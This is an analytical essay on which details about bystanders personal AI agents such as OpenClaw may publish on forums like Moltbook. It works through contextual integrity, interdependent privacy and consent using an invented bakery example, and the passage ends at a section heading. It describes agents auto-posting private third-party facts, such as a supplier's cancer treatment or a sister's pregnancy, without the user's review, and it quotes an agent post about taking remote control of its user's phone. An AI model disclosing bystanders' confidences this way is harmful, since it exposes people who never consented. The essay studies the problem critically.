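# What personal AI agents may reveal in public about the people in their users' data

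## Personal agents, public posts and the people in the user's files

A personal AI agent is an AI system that reads the accounts and files of one person, the user (called the "owner" or "principal" in some papers), and acts for them. It may sort mail, keep a calendar, shop or draft replies. During 2026 such agents went from a programmers' hobby to a mass product. OpenClaw, which the programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, is free, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat app. Meta launched a commercial agent, Muse, in early September 2026. Seven weeks later, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, by Meta executives' count (Yildirim 2026, *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*).

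Almost everything in a mailbox involves somebody besides its owner. A bystander here is anyone other than the user whom a reader could identify from the user's data, with or without a name. Bystanders include the people who wrote to the user and the people they wrote about, none of whom installed the agent. When OpenAI launched an agent that could read calendars and email, Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* asked what happens to "your family's data, or your employer's data". With Muse, the collection of bystanders' data seems deliberate. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes internal instructions telling the agent to map its users' contacts, including people who do not use Muse.

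Some personal agents also publish. A public post is text that an agent puts where anyone can read, copy and search it. A disclosure rule is a stated rule for what the agent may say there about bystanders, and a leak is a disclosure that breaks whatever norm or rule one is applying. On that definition the same sentence can be a leak under one rule and acceptable under another, so a count of leaks means little until one knows the standard behind it. (One well-developed standard, contextual integrity, asks whether information has moved in keeping with the norms of the setting it came from.)

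This section leaves out two related problems. Attackers may break into an agent, or trick it with planted instructions, to steal data, but the disclosures discussed here need no attacker. Language models may also repeat personal details from their training data, but those details entered the model before the user connected a mailbox.

Researchers have studied the second of these far more than the everyday conduct of agents. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with training data or with protecting chats from direct exposure. At most 8% dealt with leaks by agents or with two kinds of snooping that use AI. For cases where an agent passes on material from its context, their table of incidents lists the user as the victim and a malicious third party as the viewer. None of the table's rows fits very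 well when an agent mentions a bystander in passing to readers who mean no harm.

### How other people's news gets into an agent's memory

Once a user connects a mailbox, a calendar, chat accounts or a folder of documents, the agent can open whatever is there, including what other people wrote. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, observed that in OpenClaw's early months people were buying separate Mac Minis to run it, so that it could not damage their main computer, but were still connecting it to their private email. Using a separate computer did not protect the people whose information was in those emails.

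A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so an agent keeps only what it writes down. OpenClaw stores these notes as plain text files in a folder on the user's machine, according to its documentation on memory.

- `USER.md` holds the user's preferences, relationships and current projects, in the form of standing orders.
- A dated file for each day holds detailed notes on what happened.
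- `MEMORY.md` holds lasting facts and decisions, in condensed form.

The agent writes many of its notes without a request from the user. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary, but first it runs a silent turn that prompts the agent to save anything important. A background process called "dreaming" later scores the notes and moves those that keep proving useful into `MEMORY.md`. Older daily notes stay searchable by meaning as well as by exact words, so a query about a late flour delivery could bring up a note about a supplier's health.

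The fact may survive this process without its source setting (the relationship or place in which the user first received it). OpenClaw's developers advise agents to record the source, the expiry date and any limits when a note will affect later actions, though simple facts can stay short. "Deliveries late until May, supplier in cancer treatment" looks like a simple fact, but it doesn't show whether the supplier was speaking in confidence. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the standing instructions that ship with the software, also tells the agent to skip secrets unless asked to keep them, so the model has to work out whether an illness counts as a secret or only a password does.

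### From the agent's memory to a public forum

Moltbook is the best-documented place where personal agents post in public. Matt Schlicht launched it on January 28, 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site for agents only, with humans "welcome to observe". Meta bought it that March. To join, a user sends their agent a link to an instruction file. The agent registers itself and sends back a claim link, and the user posts a message on X to prove ownership. The agent's profile then links publicly to the user's X account.

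On February 2 the site displayed about 1.6 million registered agents, but when Luo, Zhang and colleagues collected the posts for *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), they found that only 20,894 agents had posted anything. Of those, 17,745 had a linked X account.

Luo and colleagues also describe the parts of the system that help produce a post. OpenClaw assembles configuration files, which the user can edit, into the system prompt, the text sent to the model with every call. The agent keeps a persistent session with the user, so earlier requests, corrections and drafts remain in the model's context when it writes. It can use local tools to open documents, notes and spreadsheets, and a scheduler can start it without a request from the user.

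In the first months, the scheduler was called heartbeat. Every 30 minutes by default, it added a prompt to the agent's session telling the agent to work through a checklist. Moltbook's joining instructions, which Willison reproduced, added an entry to that checklist telling the agent to fetch and follow the site's current instructions if at least four hours had passed since its last visit. The agent could then browse, comment, vote and post, with a nominal limit of one post every 30 minutes. OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with ordinary scheduled jobs, but according to its *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation still gets a check every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation.

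The agent's instructions forbid it to load `MEMORY.md` in group chats or other shared settings. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, an earlier version of those instructions, explained that the file holds personal material that must not reach strangers. But the rule depends on which conversation the agent is in, not on where its text will end up. A scheduled check in the main conversation counts as private, so the agent may load its long-term memory there and then write a forum post. The check also includes the conversation history. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* put a full history at around 100,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly a novel's worth, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run in a fresh session. Users had to switch on the fresh-session option, which the developers recommended as a way to save money.

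The instructions on posting have also loosened. In July 2026 the agent had to ask before any public post. By November it could send any post the user had requested and had to ask only about public actions the user had not requested. When it posts on the user's behalf, it should share "only the information intended for that audience". This is sensible and makes the agent far less tiresome to use, but one general request ("post something every week") can now count as approval of everything in the later posts. It also means that the user's intention determines what the agent may share.

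Private context may have a small influence on what agents post. Luo and colleagues compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their users' writing on X, using 43 measures of topic, values, mood and style. On 37 of them, users who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The correlations were weak, with a median of 0.067 and a maximum of 0.174, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the half of agents with no public self-description, 33 of the 37 correlations still held. The researchers think agents most likely pick up their users' habits through everyday use, but they could not see the private configuration files, so deliberate set-up may explain some of the resemblance. They also found personal information about users in the posts of about a third of the agents.

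Moltbook data also calls for caution because some of the "agents" were people. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported in the site's second week that humans appeared to be role-playing as AI there, and anyone who copied the agents' commands could post directly. Still, many posts read like ordinary agent work. In one that Willison quoted, an agent explained how it had gained remote control of its user's phone. The post is a useful technical note, but it also gives the user's first name, the model of the phone and the subjects of the videos that came up in the user's TikTok feed.

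### Why a public post differs from an email

When an agent drafts an email to one person, the user can ask whether that person should know what it says. The readers of a public post may include other agents and their users, journalists, the bystander and the bystander's employer. A detail that is harmless for nearly all of them to know may matter a great deal to one, and the agent cannot find out in advance who that is.

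The text also lasts, because other people copy it. Moltbook had a search box for posts and comments in its first week, and it offered a public interface that let programs download posts in bulk. Luo and colleagues used that interface to collect 86,497 posts. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from some 185,000 active agents. These researchers were not looking for information about particular people, but someone who is could use the same method. A user who regrets a post can delete the original but cannot recall the copies.

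Readers can also combine a post with information from elsewhere. A post that names nobody still appears under a profile that links to the user's X account, which may show the user's name, town and friends. With those details, a reader can work out who "my human's sister" is. AI has made this kind of search easier. Mireshghallah and Li show an example in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment buried in a web page's code. Even a pet's name can be sensitive, because websites use such details to let people back into their accounts. An agent that checks a draft for names and addresses will miss most of these risks, because the other information needed to identify someone is elsewhere on the web.

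### An invented example: Maya's bakery

The following case is invented. Maya runs a bakery in a small town. Her personal agent reads her email, her family's group chat, her messages with staff and the bakery's documents, and she has asked it to publish a weekly diary of the business on a public forum. She likes the diary to be frank and a little funny, and she rarely reads it before it goes up. Among much else, her data contain these five things:

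- Her sister is pregnant. The sister has told only the family, in the group chat.
- A supplier is having treatment for cancer, and gave this in an email as the reason for late deliveries.
- An employee has asked Maya, in a private message, for an advance on next month's pay.
- A customer has published a review of the bakery on a public website.
- Her landlord has sent her a threatening message.

Any of the five could appear in the diary for ordinary reasons. The supplier's illness explains why the bakery had no rye bread on Tuesday. The review is part of the week's news, good or bad. The landlord's message may be the most important thing that happened to the business all month, and Maya may well want people to know about it. The sister's pregnancy has little to do with the bakery, but suppose Maya once told the agent not to give her sister early shifts. `USER.md` might now contain the line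 "Never schedule my sister before nine; she is pregnant", and the agent would have that line available each time it wrote about who was working that week.

The supplier's email arrives on Monday. During a scheduled inbox check, the agent reads that the flour will be late and records the delay and the reason in the day's notes. On Sunday it drafts the diary entry from the week's notes: "No rye till Thursday. Our flour supplier is having chemo, so be nice about it." The draft is kind, accurate and relevant. It doesn't name the supplier, but the town has only one, so readers can work out who it is. Maya asked for the diary, so under OpenClaw's current instructions the agent can post the entry without asking her again.

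## When a flow of information is appropriate: contextual integrity

Whether the agent should publish the draft about Maya's flour supplier depends on more than the good intentions behind it. Privacy researchers most often approach such questions through contextual integrity, which judges a disclosure by the norms of the setting the information came from. Helen Nissenbaum introduced it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, a problem American law did little to address. As Diamantis (2025) recounts in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law treated anything a person had ever made available to a third party as public, and let others do more or less what they liked with it. On that view, the supplier gave up any claim to privacy by emailing Maya.

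Nissenbaum borrowed from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that social life divides into spheres, such as the family, the clinic and the shop, each with its own rules. These include norms about who tells what to whom. Some are laws or professional oaths, but many are habits that people notice only when somebody breaks them, as when someone tells others about a friend's troubled marriage. The 2004 article separated norms of appropriateness (which information belongs in a setting) from norms of distribution (how it may travel from one person to another). Breaching either kind counted as a violation. In later work, including her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum described a single kind of norm with several parts.

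### The five parameters

An information flow is one passage of information from one party to another. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains that she chose the word because alternatives such as "share" and "collect" smuggle in assumptions. A full description of a flow names five things:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
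- the subject, whom it is about
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it passes: "in confidence", "with the subject's consent", "for sale", "as the law requires" and so on.

This description identifies people by their roles. The name "Maya" is too vague, because she is a sister in the family chat, an employer in her messages with staff and a tenant when her landlord writes. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, write a norm as a tuple, an ordered list with one slot for each parameter. In one of their examples, a patient's doctor may send the patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient requests a referral. The norm would not cover sending the record to an employer, or sending it in return for payment instead of at the patient's request.

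The theory is useful largely for identifying changes that people overlook. Nissenbaum argues that installing a camera in a street changes the transmission principle, even though passers-by could already see one another, because the people on film can no longer see who is watching them. Similarly, court records that move from a filing room to the web are as public as before, but comparing all five parameters before and after the move can show that the flow has changed.

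She therefore insists on filling in every slot, and reports that people interpret a description with gaps in different ways. She does allow a slot to be left out when the setting makes its value clear. In a clinic, for example, one can usually assume that the subject is the patient. A personal agent can seldom make such assumptions, because one mailbox holds family news, staff matters and the landlord's letters.

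### How this differs from secrecy and from control

Contextual integrity competes with two older ideas of privacy. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give a standard version of each. Ruth Gavison describes privacy as a limit on other people's access to a person, while Charles Fried describes it as the control people have over information about themselves.

Nissenbaum starts with no presumption against disclosure, because she doesn't equate privacy with secrecy. An eavesdropper on a conversation doesn't always violate anyone's privacy, and a tenant who gives a building's owner details of their finances loses no privacy, because both sides expect that flow. Withholding information can also violate privacy. Benthall and Cummings point out that, on this theory, a world where patients could not tell their doctors about their health would have less privacy. So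 hiding the reason for the late flour from Maya would not be the safe choice for an agent, since the supplier wrote the email so that she would know.

Control works better, because consent often matters. But in contextual integrity the subject's consent is only one transmission principle among many, and for some flows it is the wrong one. Public health officials may need to hear about an infection whether or not the patient agrees. Control also gives odd results when the subject has behaved badly. If everyone could decide who sees information about them, Maya's landlord could forbid her to show the threatening message to a lawyer. Nissenbaum is equally critical of "notice and choice", the practice of telling people about a data use and letting them refuse, because it allows any use once the subject has clicked to agree. The problem is worse with a personal agent, because Maya is the one who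 clicks, even when the information is about her sister.

### The two-step test

An evaluator of a new practice describes the information flow by its five parameters and compares it with the established norm of the setting. If they don't match, there is a prima facie violation, meaning that the flow is wrong unless a good reason justifies it.

The evaluator then looks for such a reason in three layers. The first is who gains and who loses, the second is ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and the third is the purposes of the setting itself. Nissenbaum's main example is medical confidentiality. Patients have an interest in keeping their records private, but employers who want healthy recruits and companies with a new drug to sell have interests too, and an argument about interests alone may never be settled. The purpose of medicine settles it, because patients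 who fear that their records will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can also favor disclosure over a patient's privacy, as when reports of illness let officials trace a toxic chemical or a dirty restaurant.

When technology has created a setting with no norms of its own, evaluators start from an analogy. Diamantis describes how Nissenbaum compared search engines with public libraries. A library that passed on a reader's borrowing history would break a norm, so a search company that passes on a user's search history is suspect too. The sharing might still be found appropriate at the second step, for instance if the company shared the history only to put people in touch with relevant experts.

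### Norms in logical form

Norms must be more exact than this for software to enforce them. *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, expresses part of the theory in temporal logic, which has operators for "at some time in the past" and "at some time in the future". Its norms are either positive, allowing a flow if some condition holds, or negative, allowing a flow only if some condition holds.

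DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, extended the method to everything that two American laws require about passing information on. HIPAA covers health records and GLBA covers financial ones. HIPAA contains a positive norm under which a hospital may disclose health information for treatment, and a negative norm under which it may disclose psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorization, with a few exceptions. The researchers combined the norms as follows, in plain notation:

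```
may_send(sender, recipient, message) =
      at least one positive norm is satisfied
  AND every negative norm is satisfied

At all times: if send(sender, recipient, message)
              then may_send(sender, recipient, message)
```

Under this rule, a prohibition always overrides a permission. Barth and colleagues guessed that privacy laws work this way, and DeYoung and colleagues later found that HIPAA and GLBA do.

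Under GLBA, a company that receives customer data from a bank may pass it to another outside company only if the bank could lawfully have done so itself. A similar rule for personal agents would let an agent publish only what its user could properly have published. This would prevent anyone from treating the agent as a new sender with no obligations, but it would not settle what the user may publish.

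Writing norms out like this takes a lot of work. The two laws came to about 120 pages, including the legal text and explanations, and they were at least already in writing, while nobody has written down the norms of Maya's family. DeYoung and colleagues also warn that "norm" in their paper means only a clause turned into a formula, which may not match what society thinks proper.

### The sister's pregnancy as two flows

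In the order sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle, the sister's message to Maya and the agent's possible diary entry look like this:

```
(sister, Maya, sister, pregnancy, in confidence within the family)
(Maya's agent, everyone, sister, pregnancy, published without conditions)
```

Both lines have the same subject and information type, but the sender, recipient and transmission principle differ. A filter that looked only for sensitive topics would treat the two flows alike, so it would either block the family chat or let the post through. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) defend the use of data categories in privacy rules against the view that AI can now infer everything from everything, but they too reject any rule based on the category alone.

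To run the formal test one needs the family's norms. Suppose they are these:

- Positive: a woman may tell her family that she is pregnant.
- Positive: a relative may mention a pregnancy to other people if the woman has announced it publicly.
- Negative: anyone who heard of a pregnancy in confidence may pass the news on only if the woman has agreed or has since announced it.

The sister's message satisfies the norm about telling one's family, and the negative norm doesn't apply to her because the news is her own. No positive norm covers the agent's post, because the agent is not the pregnant woman and she has announced nothing. The post also breaks the negative norm, because she has not agreed. These conditions refer to past events, so the logic must represent time. If the sister announces the pregnancy in June, a sentence that would have been a leak in May is no longer one.

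The second step of Nissenbaum's test doesn't justify the post. The detail makes Maya's diary a little livelier, but her sister can no longer choose when to tell her employer and her friends, and may have to share bad news with strangers if the pregnancy goes wrong. The post also works against the purposes of the setting. People tell their families things early because they expect the news to stay there. A sister who reads hers on a forum will tell Maya less next time, and so may the rest of the family.

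This case is easy, but an agent could still get it wrong because the scheduling note about her in its memory file, `USER.md`, keeps only the subject and the information type. An agent that starts from that note cannot apply the test without the other three parameters.

The example also strains the theory in two places. Maya gave the agent this fact to help with the rota, and the agent would be using it to write a diary, but none of the five parameters records what a piece of information is for. Anupam Datta, one of Nissenbaum's collaborators, has urged her to add use as a further parameter, and in 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". The tuple also has a single slot for the subject, which Benthall and Cummings count as a limitation, and the pregnancy presumably concerns a father as well. (Information about several people raises questions of its own about consent.)

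### Public posts and forums without settled norms

Recipients in this theory have roles, and "everyone" is not a role. One way to deal with this is to treat the public as a recipient. People already have norms about what the public may know. For example, they expect to be able to look up how their elected representatives voted, but not how their neighbours did. This approach is workable, but it hides the fact that the damage from a post often comes from one particular reader.

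The alternative is to treat a public post as many flows, one to each possible reader. The formal rule then requires every flow to pass, so one improper recipient is enough to block the post. That gives the right answer for the sister's pregnancy, since her employer might read about it. But applying the rule to everything would leave the diary nearly empty, because for almost any fact there is probably some reader who shouldn't have it. A rival bakery, for example, might read that Maya has run short of rye flour.

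Contextual integrity is also hard to apply to the forum. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) observes that formal models such as the one by Barth and colleagues assume explicit norms, familiar settings and fixed roles, and that social networks have none of these. Moltbook has also had less than a year to develop norms. An agent that is like a newspaper columnist writing about daily life has some licence to mention the people Maya deals with, while one that is like a secretary who opens the boss's mail has almost none. The theory does not determine which comparison is right, and whether the agent may mention the supplier's chemotherapy may depend on it.

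The two versions of the theory also differ on flows that no norm addresses. In Nissenbaum's prose, a flow is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of the setting "or at least" does not contravene them, so such a flow seems to pass. In the formal version, a flow needs at least one positive norm in its favour, so it fails. This difference hardly matters where there are many norms, but it decides most cases on a new forum with almost none.

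Many facts can be judged without forum norms, however, because the norms of the setting they came from still apply. The family's understanding about the pregnancy holds wherever the news might go, so a post on Moltbook would break it whatever the forum's customs are. The lack of forum norms is a problem only when the norms of the source setting are also unclear, as with the supplier's email, a business message that gave a medical reason and did not ask for discretion.

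Nissenbaum later accepted that many new practices like these have no sensible precedent, and that an evaluator can then skip the comparison and consider interests, values and purposes directly. Readers of the diary want to know when the rye bread will be back. They learn as much about that from "Our flour delivery is late" as from the diagnosis, and publishing the diagnosis could lead customers to doubt the supplier's future deliveries and leave. The analysis favours leaving the diagnosis out, even with no norm to appeal to.

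### Objections to the theory

Norms differ between groups. Some families announce a pregnancy at once and others wait for months. In Nissenbaum's account, norms can vary over time and between cultures, and some are known only locally. An agent should therefore follow the norm Maya's family actually has, rather than infer it from the average family. This is sound as theory, but it doesn't help much when people in the same setting disagree. Michael Tschantz, a computer scientist, worked with Nissenbaum on a formal model that would allow for some kinds of disagreement. Their progress report, *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019), conceded that the theory's notion of a norm is "difficult to precisely pin down". Diamantis lists earlier critics, among them Michael Birnhack and James Rule, who argued that careful analysts could apply the theory to the same facts and reach different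 conclusions.

Existing norms can also be unjust. One of Nissenbaum's examples of a norm is that people do not ask their co-workers what they earn. That silence protects some people from embarrassment, but it arguably also makes it easier for employers to pay people unequally. She replies that the second step exists to expose such norms. She grants that critical theorists may find her trust in established practice naive, since practices often last because they suit the powerful, and she offers only the "hope" that a clear-eyed evaluation will reveal this. That may be enough for a scholar with time to think, but software may well apply only the first step, which is much easier to automate, and would then enforce bad norms along with good ones.

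A related complaint is that the theory favours the status quo. Nissenbaum deliberately presumes in favour of established norms because she regards them as compromises that a society has already reached between competing interests. This presumption can be overturned. Otherwise, she writes, the theory could be used to describe norms but never to judge them.

Diamantis has the opposite worry, that the presumption is too easy to overturn. Judges who applied the theory would have to weigh vague social purposes, and companies that can afford good lawyers and appear in court often would usually argue more persuasively about those purposes. This prediction has no record of decided cases to support it, and Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better. Still, the worry applies quite well to agents. When an agent weighs the purposes of a post, the bystander is not there to answer the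 user who wants it published. A bias towards the established norm then looks like an advantage, because it requires the side that wants to publish to make the case for doing so.

### What language-model research has kept of the theory

Contextual integrity has become popular among people who test and train language models, but some specialists doubt that their work really applies the theory. In *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) checked whether nine works that invoke the theory follow four principles from Nissenbaum's 2019 article.

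| Principle | Works that follow it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 |
| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 |
| Five parameters describe a flow | 7 |
| An ethical evaluation tests whether the norms are legitimate | 0 |

Most researchers, in other words, have kept the five-part description and dropped nearly everything else. Many measure the "leakage" of private data or check whether an agent shares more than its task needs, which are versions of secrecy. In place of norms they use laws or the opinions of survey respondents. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept neither as a substitute. It may be legal to photograph a stranger on a train, and the stranger may still have a complaint. Respondents may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, although it serves the purposes of medicine. (How well surveys can measure norms is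 a question for auditors.)

*GoldCoin* (2024), one of the nine, shows how the substitution happens. Fan and colleagues trained models on invented cases built from HIPAA. Following the theory's full structure, their rules permit or forbid a flow based on the roles of sender, recipient and subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. But they took the norms from the statute because they considered social expectations "challenging to define and subjective". That may be reasonable for a hospital, but HIPAA does not bind a bakery, so a model that had learned privacy from HIPAA alone would have no rule against telling a whole town about the supplier's chemotherapy.

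Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mainly ask researchers to stop describing tests of legal compliance or secrecy as tests of contextual integrity. They do not call the nine works useless. Their request is fair, but their own proposal for finding norms is harder to use. They suggest deliberation among groups such as academics, government representatives and industry professionals, which no developer can arrange for every kind of post. Their examples of these groups also leave out the people the information is about.

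However, somebody has to supply the norm. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) start from this point in *Privacy Conductor*, which describes a system for controlling which documents a model may see. They argue that contextual integrity evaluates a flow against a norm but does not determine what the norm should be, so an accountable person or body must write it in advance, and the model should have no part in the decision. In a clinic, it is fairly clear who should write it. For the diary, the obvious candidate is Maya, who has authority over her agent but not over her sister's news.

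## Information that belongs to more than one person: consent and law

Maya's sister doesn't fully control the news either. She has told her family, and any of them can now repeat it or connect the group chat to software. Researchers use the term "interdependent privacy" for situations like this, where one person's privacy depends on what other people share. *Interdependent Privacy* (Biczók and Chia, 2013) introduced the term to describe Facebook users giving outside apps access to their friends' data. That practice later became notorious through the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and through them the company obtained information on more than 71 million people, or 263 others for each person who took the quiz (Kamleitner and Mitchell, *Your Data Is My Data*, 2019).

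*A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) gives an older example involving email. Benjamin Mako Hill ran his own mail server for 15 years to keep his messages private, then worked out that Google had most of them anyway because his friends used Gmail. A personal agent puts the supplier in a similar position, because however careful the supplier is, Maya's software determines where the email about the chemotherapy goes.

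### Shared data and correlated data

Humbert and colleagues trace the problem to two sources. The simpler source is data that directly involve several people, such as a group photo, a chat or an employee's message about pay. All five items in Maya's files are this kind of data.

The other source is correlation: data that seem to concern one person can reveal something about another. Suppose the diary says "I'm going to be an aunt". The sentence is about Maya, and a filter that looked for mentions of her sister would let it through, but Maya has only one sibling. Usually the link is a matter of probability, and researchers measure it with Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance of one fact in light of another. Suppose Maya writes that she carries a rare gene variant, found in one person in 500. If her sister carried it too, she would have it from a parent, who would have had an even chance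 of passing it to Maya. So for a reader of the diary:

```
P(sister carries it | Maya carries it)
   = P(Maya carries it | sister carries it) × P(sister carries it) / P(Maya carries it)
   = 1/2 × 1/500 ÷ 1/500
   = 1/2
```

Maya has published only her own test result, but readers can now infer that her sister has a 50% chance of carrying the variant, up from 0.2%.

*Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2019) lists differences between people, along with social ties and similarities, as a reason one person's privacy can depend on what is disclosed about others. If the bakery has three employees and the diary praises two of them for never having asked for an advance, readers will wonder whether the third has asked for one.

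Requiring everyone's consent is hard because relatives' health information is correlated. If Maya needed permission for any statement that changed the odds of a relative having a condition, she could publish almost nothing about her own health. Her gene test and her sister's message both expose the sister, but a workable rule probably has to treat them differently because only the message was entrusted to Maya.

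### What a confidant owes

The communication scholar Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management describes what happens when one person tells another something private. According to *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality* (Petronio and Reierson, 2009), people believe that they own information about themselves and have the right to control who gets it. Telling somebody makes that person a co-owner. Ideally the two then agree on rules for passing the information on. Often they don't, or they understand the rules differently, and they fail to manage the information together, which the theory calls "boundary turbulence".

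Petronio and Reierson describe a co-owner who is more like a trustee. The original owner expects the confidant to have "fiduciary responsibilities", meaning a duty to handle the information as the owner would. The term "co-owner" is slightly misleading, because it suggests that Maya may do as she likes with her share.

Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, divide the rules into three kinds. Linkage rules determine who else may know, permeability rules how much they may know, and control rules how much the confidant may decide alone. Some owners spell these out ("don't tell anybody but..."), while others leave the confidant a lot of discretion ("tell whoever you trust"). For the pregnancy, the family's rules might be that only relatives may know, that they may know everything, and that anyone who wants to tell an outsider must ask first. The supplier's email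 came with no rules. Maya may presumably tell her staff why the flour is late, since they have to plan around it, but she would have to guess whether she may tell anyone else.

The theory describes what people expect, and an expectation doesn't create a duty by itself. Confidants also regularly fail to meet these expectations. Petronio and Child report that research is inconsistent on whether recipients follow the owner's rules, and Petronio and Reierson cite a study of families with a sick child in which other relatives were the most likely to share the diagnosis without the parents' permission. In one study that Petronio and Child review, people reported more anger, fear and sadness when more people had received their private information. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that breaches may hurt more when they happen in posts that anyone can read.

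A personal agent can fit into this theory in two ways. If it is a tool, like a notebook, Maya's duties to her sister apply to whatever it publishes. If it is a new confidant, Maya shared her sister's information with it when she connected the family chat, so her sister had grounds to complain before the agent posted anything.

### Realise, recognise, respect

Kamleitner and Mitchell wanted to know why people who would never hand a stranger their mother's phone number give an app their whole address book. For a year they collected stories of people passing on other people's data or property, from the media, web forums, conversations and their own lives, and asked what would have prevented each incident. This method cannot show how common each failure is, but it gave them a useful sequence. To protect someone else's information, a person must do three things in order:

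1. Realise that information is moving. The owner of an always-on speaker fails here when guests have an intimate conversation beside it.
2. Recognise that somebody else has a stake in it. A father fails here when he proudly posts pictures of his child's first time on the potty.
3. Respect that stake, by holding the information back, asking permission or altering it. A friend fails here who gets drunk and lets slip another friend's leukaemia.

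The sequence assumes that one person takes all three steps, but delegating to an agent splits them between the user and the agent. Maya would recognise her sister's stake immediately, but she rarely reads the diary before the agent publishes it, so she may not realise that it mentions the pregnancy. The agent has the finished text and can publish it, but it may be working from a note that reads only "she is pregnant".

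The agent itself is probably most likely to fail at recognition. Kamleitner and Mitchell point out that apps ask for access to "your" contacts, which makes it easy to forget that the details belong to other people. A file named `USER.md` has much the same effect. In *IDP-Bench*, Hussain, Vincent and colleagues (2026) found that most of the open models they tested could identify co-owned data but were less able to name the other people involved.

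The last step is difficult for an agent too. It could email the sister for permission, but Maya may not want her software writing to her family about a pregnancy. It could replace a name with "a supplier", but that still identifies the supplier in a town with only one. Better warnings for users may not be enough either. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues found in *Addressing the Address Books’ (Interdependent) Privacy Issues* that people knew sharing their address books put others at risk but were still comfortable granting access.

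### Can Maya consent for her sister?

A defender of the diary could reply that Maya agreed to all of this. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Maya agreed to let the agent read her accounts and publish a weekly diary.
2. Whatever the agent does within her instructions counts as her own act.
3. Maya may disclose what is in her accounts, or consent to its disclosure for the people it concerns.
4. So her consent covers whatever the diary reveals about her sister.

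Maya agreed to the general idea of a diary before any entries were written. If she set it up in January and her sister told the family about the pregnancy in April, Maya can't have had that in mind. Approving each entry would fix this problem with her consent.

Treating the agent's act as Maya's is reasonable, and it helps bystanders because she can't blame the software. But it gives the agent only the authority she has. If a boss tells an employee to sell the neighbour's car, the sale isn't valid just because the employee followed orders. The argument therefore depends on whether Maya may disclose the pregnancy or consent for her sister.

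Parents can consent for small children, and an adult can appoint someone to speak for her. Maya's sister is a competent adult who has appointed nobody. By writing in the family chat, she allowed the others to talk about the news among themselves, and she might not mind if Maya's phone read the message aloud, but she did not give permission to publish it.

The news may now be partly Maya's own, but if any co-owner could publish without the others' consent, confiding in a family would be pointless, because its least discreet member would decide for everybody. Humbert and Huguenin's *Interdependent Privacy (IDP)* describes cryptographic tools for the opposite rule, which release shared data only if every co-owner consents. That suits a photo of four friends, but requiring consent from the thousands of correspondents in a mailbox would make the diary impossible.

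The argument fails at its third premise for the pregnancy, and very likely for the supplier's illness too, because it equates having information with having a right to pass it on. Kamleitner and Mitchell find the same assumption behind much privacy policy. But Maya sometimes does have that right. For example, she needs nobody's consent to mention a review that the customer has already published.

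### The right to tell one's own story

A strict consent rule also has drawbacks for the user. Maya could not write about becoming an aunt until her sister allowed it, and few people could publish an honest memoir. Because lives overlap, an account that leaves out everyone who objects may well be false. The rule would also let people like the landlord veto what users say about them, a problem that matters most to victims of abuse.

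Europe's highest court considered a version of this case involving Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish. In late 1998 she built some web pages at home for parishioners. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), she described her own and 18 colleagues' jobs and hobbies in a mildly humorous tone, giving first names and sometimes full names. She also wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. Sweden fined Lindqvist 4,000 kronor, about 450 euros.

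In *Lindqvist*, a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, Mrs Lindqvist argued that private people who make web pages in their spare time are exercising their freedom of expression. She said that trivial or already well-known details do no significant harm to anyone's private life, and that requiring prior consent is disproportionate to that harm. The Dutch government observed that the European Convention on Human Rights ranks neither free expression nor privacy above the other.

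Her argument is a good one when the writer chose each sentence, but it is weaker for Maya's diary, because the agent took the mention of chemotherapy from an email that Maya may never have thought of publishing. People who hire ghostwriters may still call the books their own, but they normally read the manuscript first. If Maya reads the entry and decides to keep the line, her claim to be telling her own story becomes much stronger, although the supplier is no better off.

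The right also covers some facts better than others. The missing rye bread and the landlord's message to Maya are both part of her week. The supplier's diagnosis explains something that happened to her, but the diagnosis is part of the supplier's life, and Maya can tell her story without mentioning it.

### European law and the household exemption

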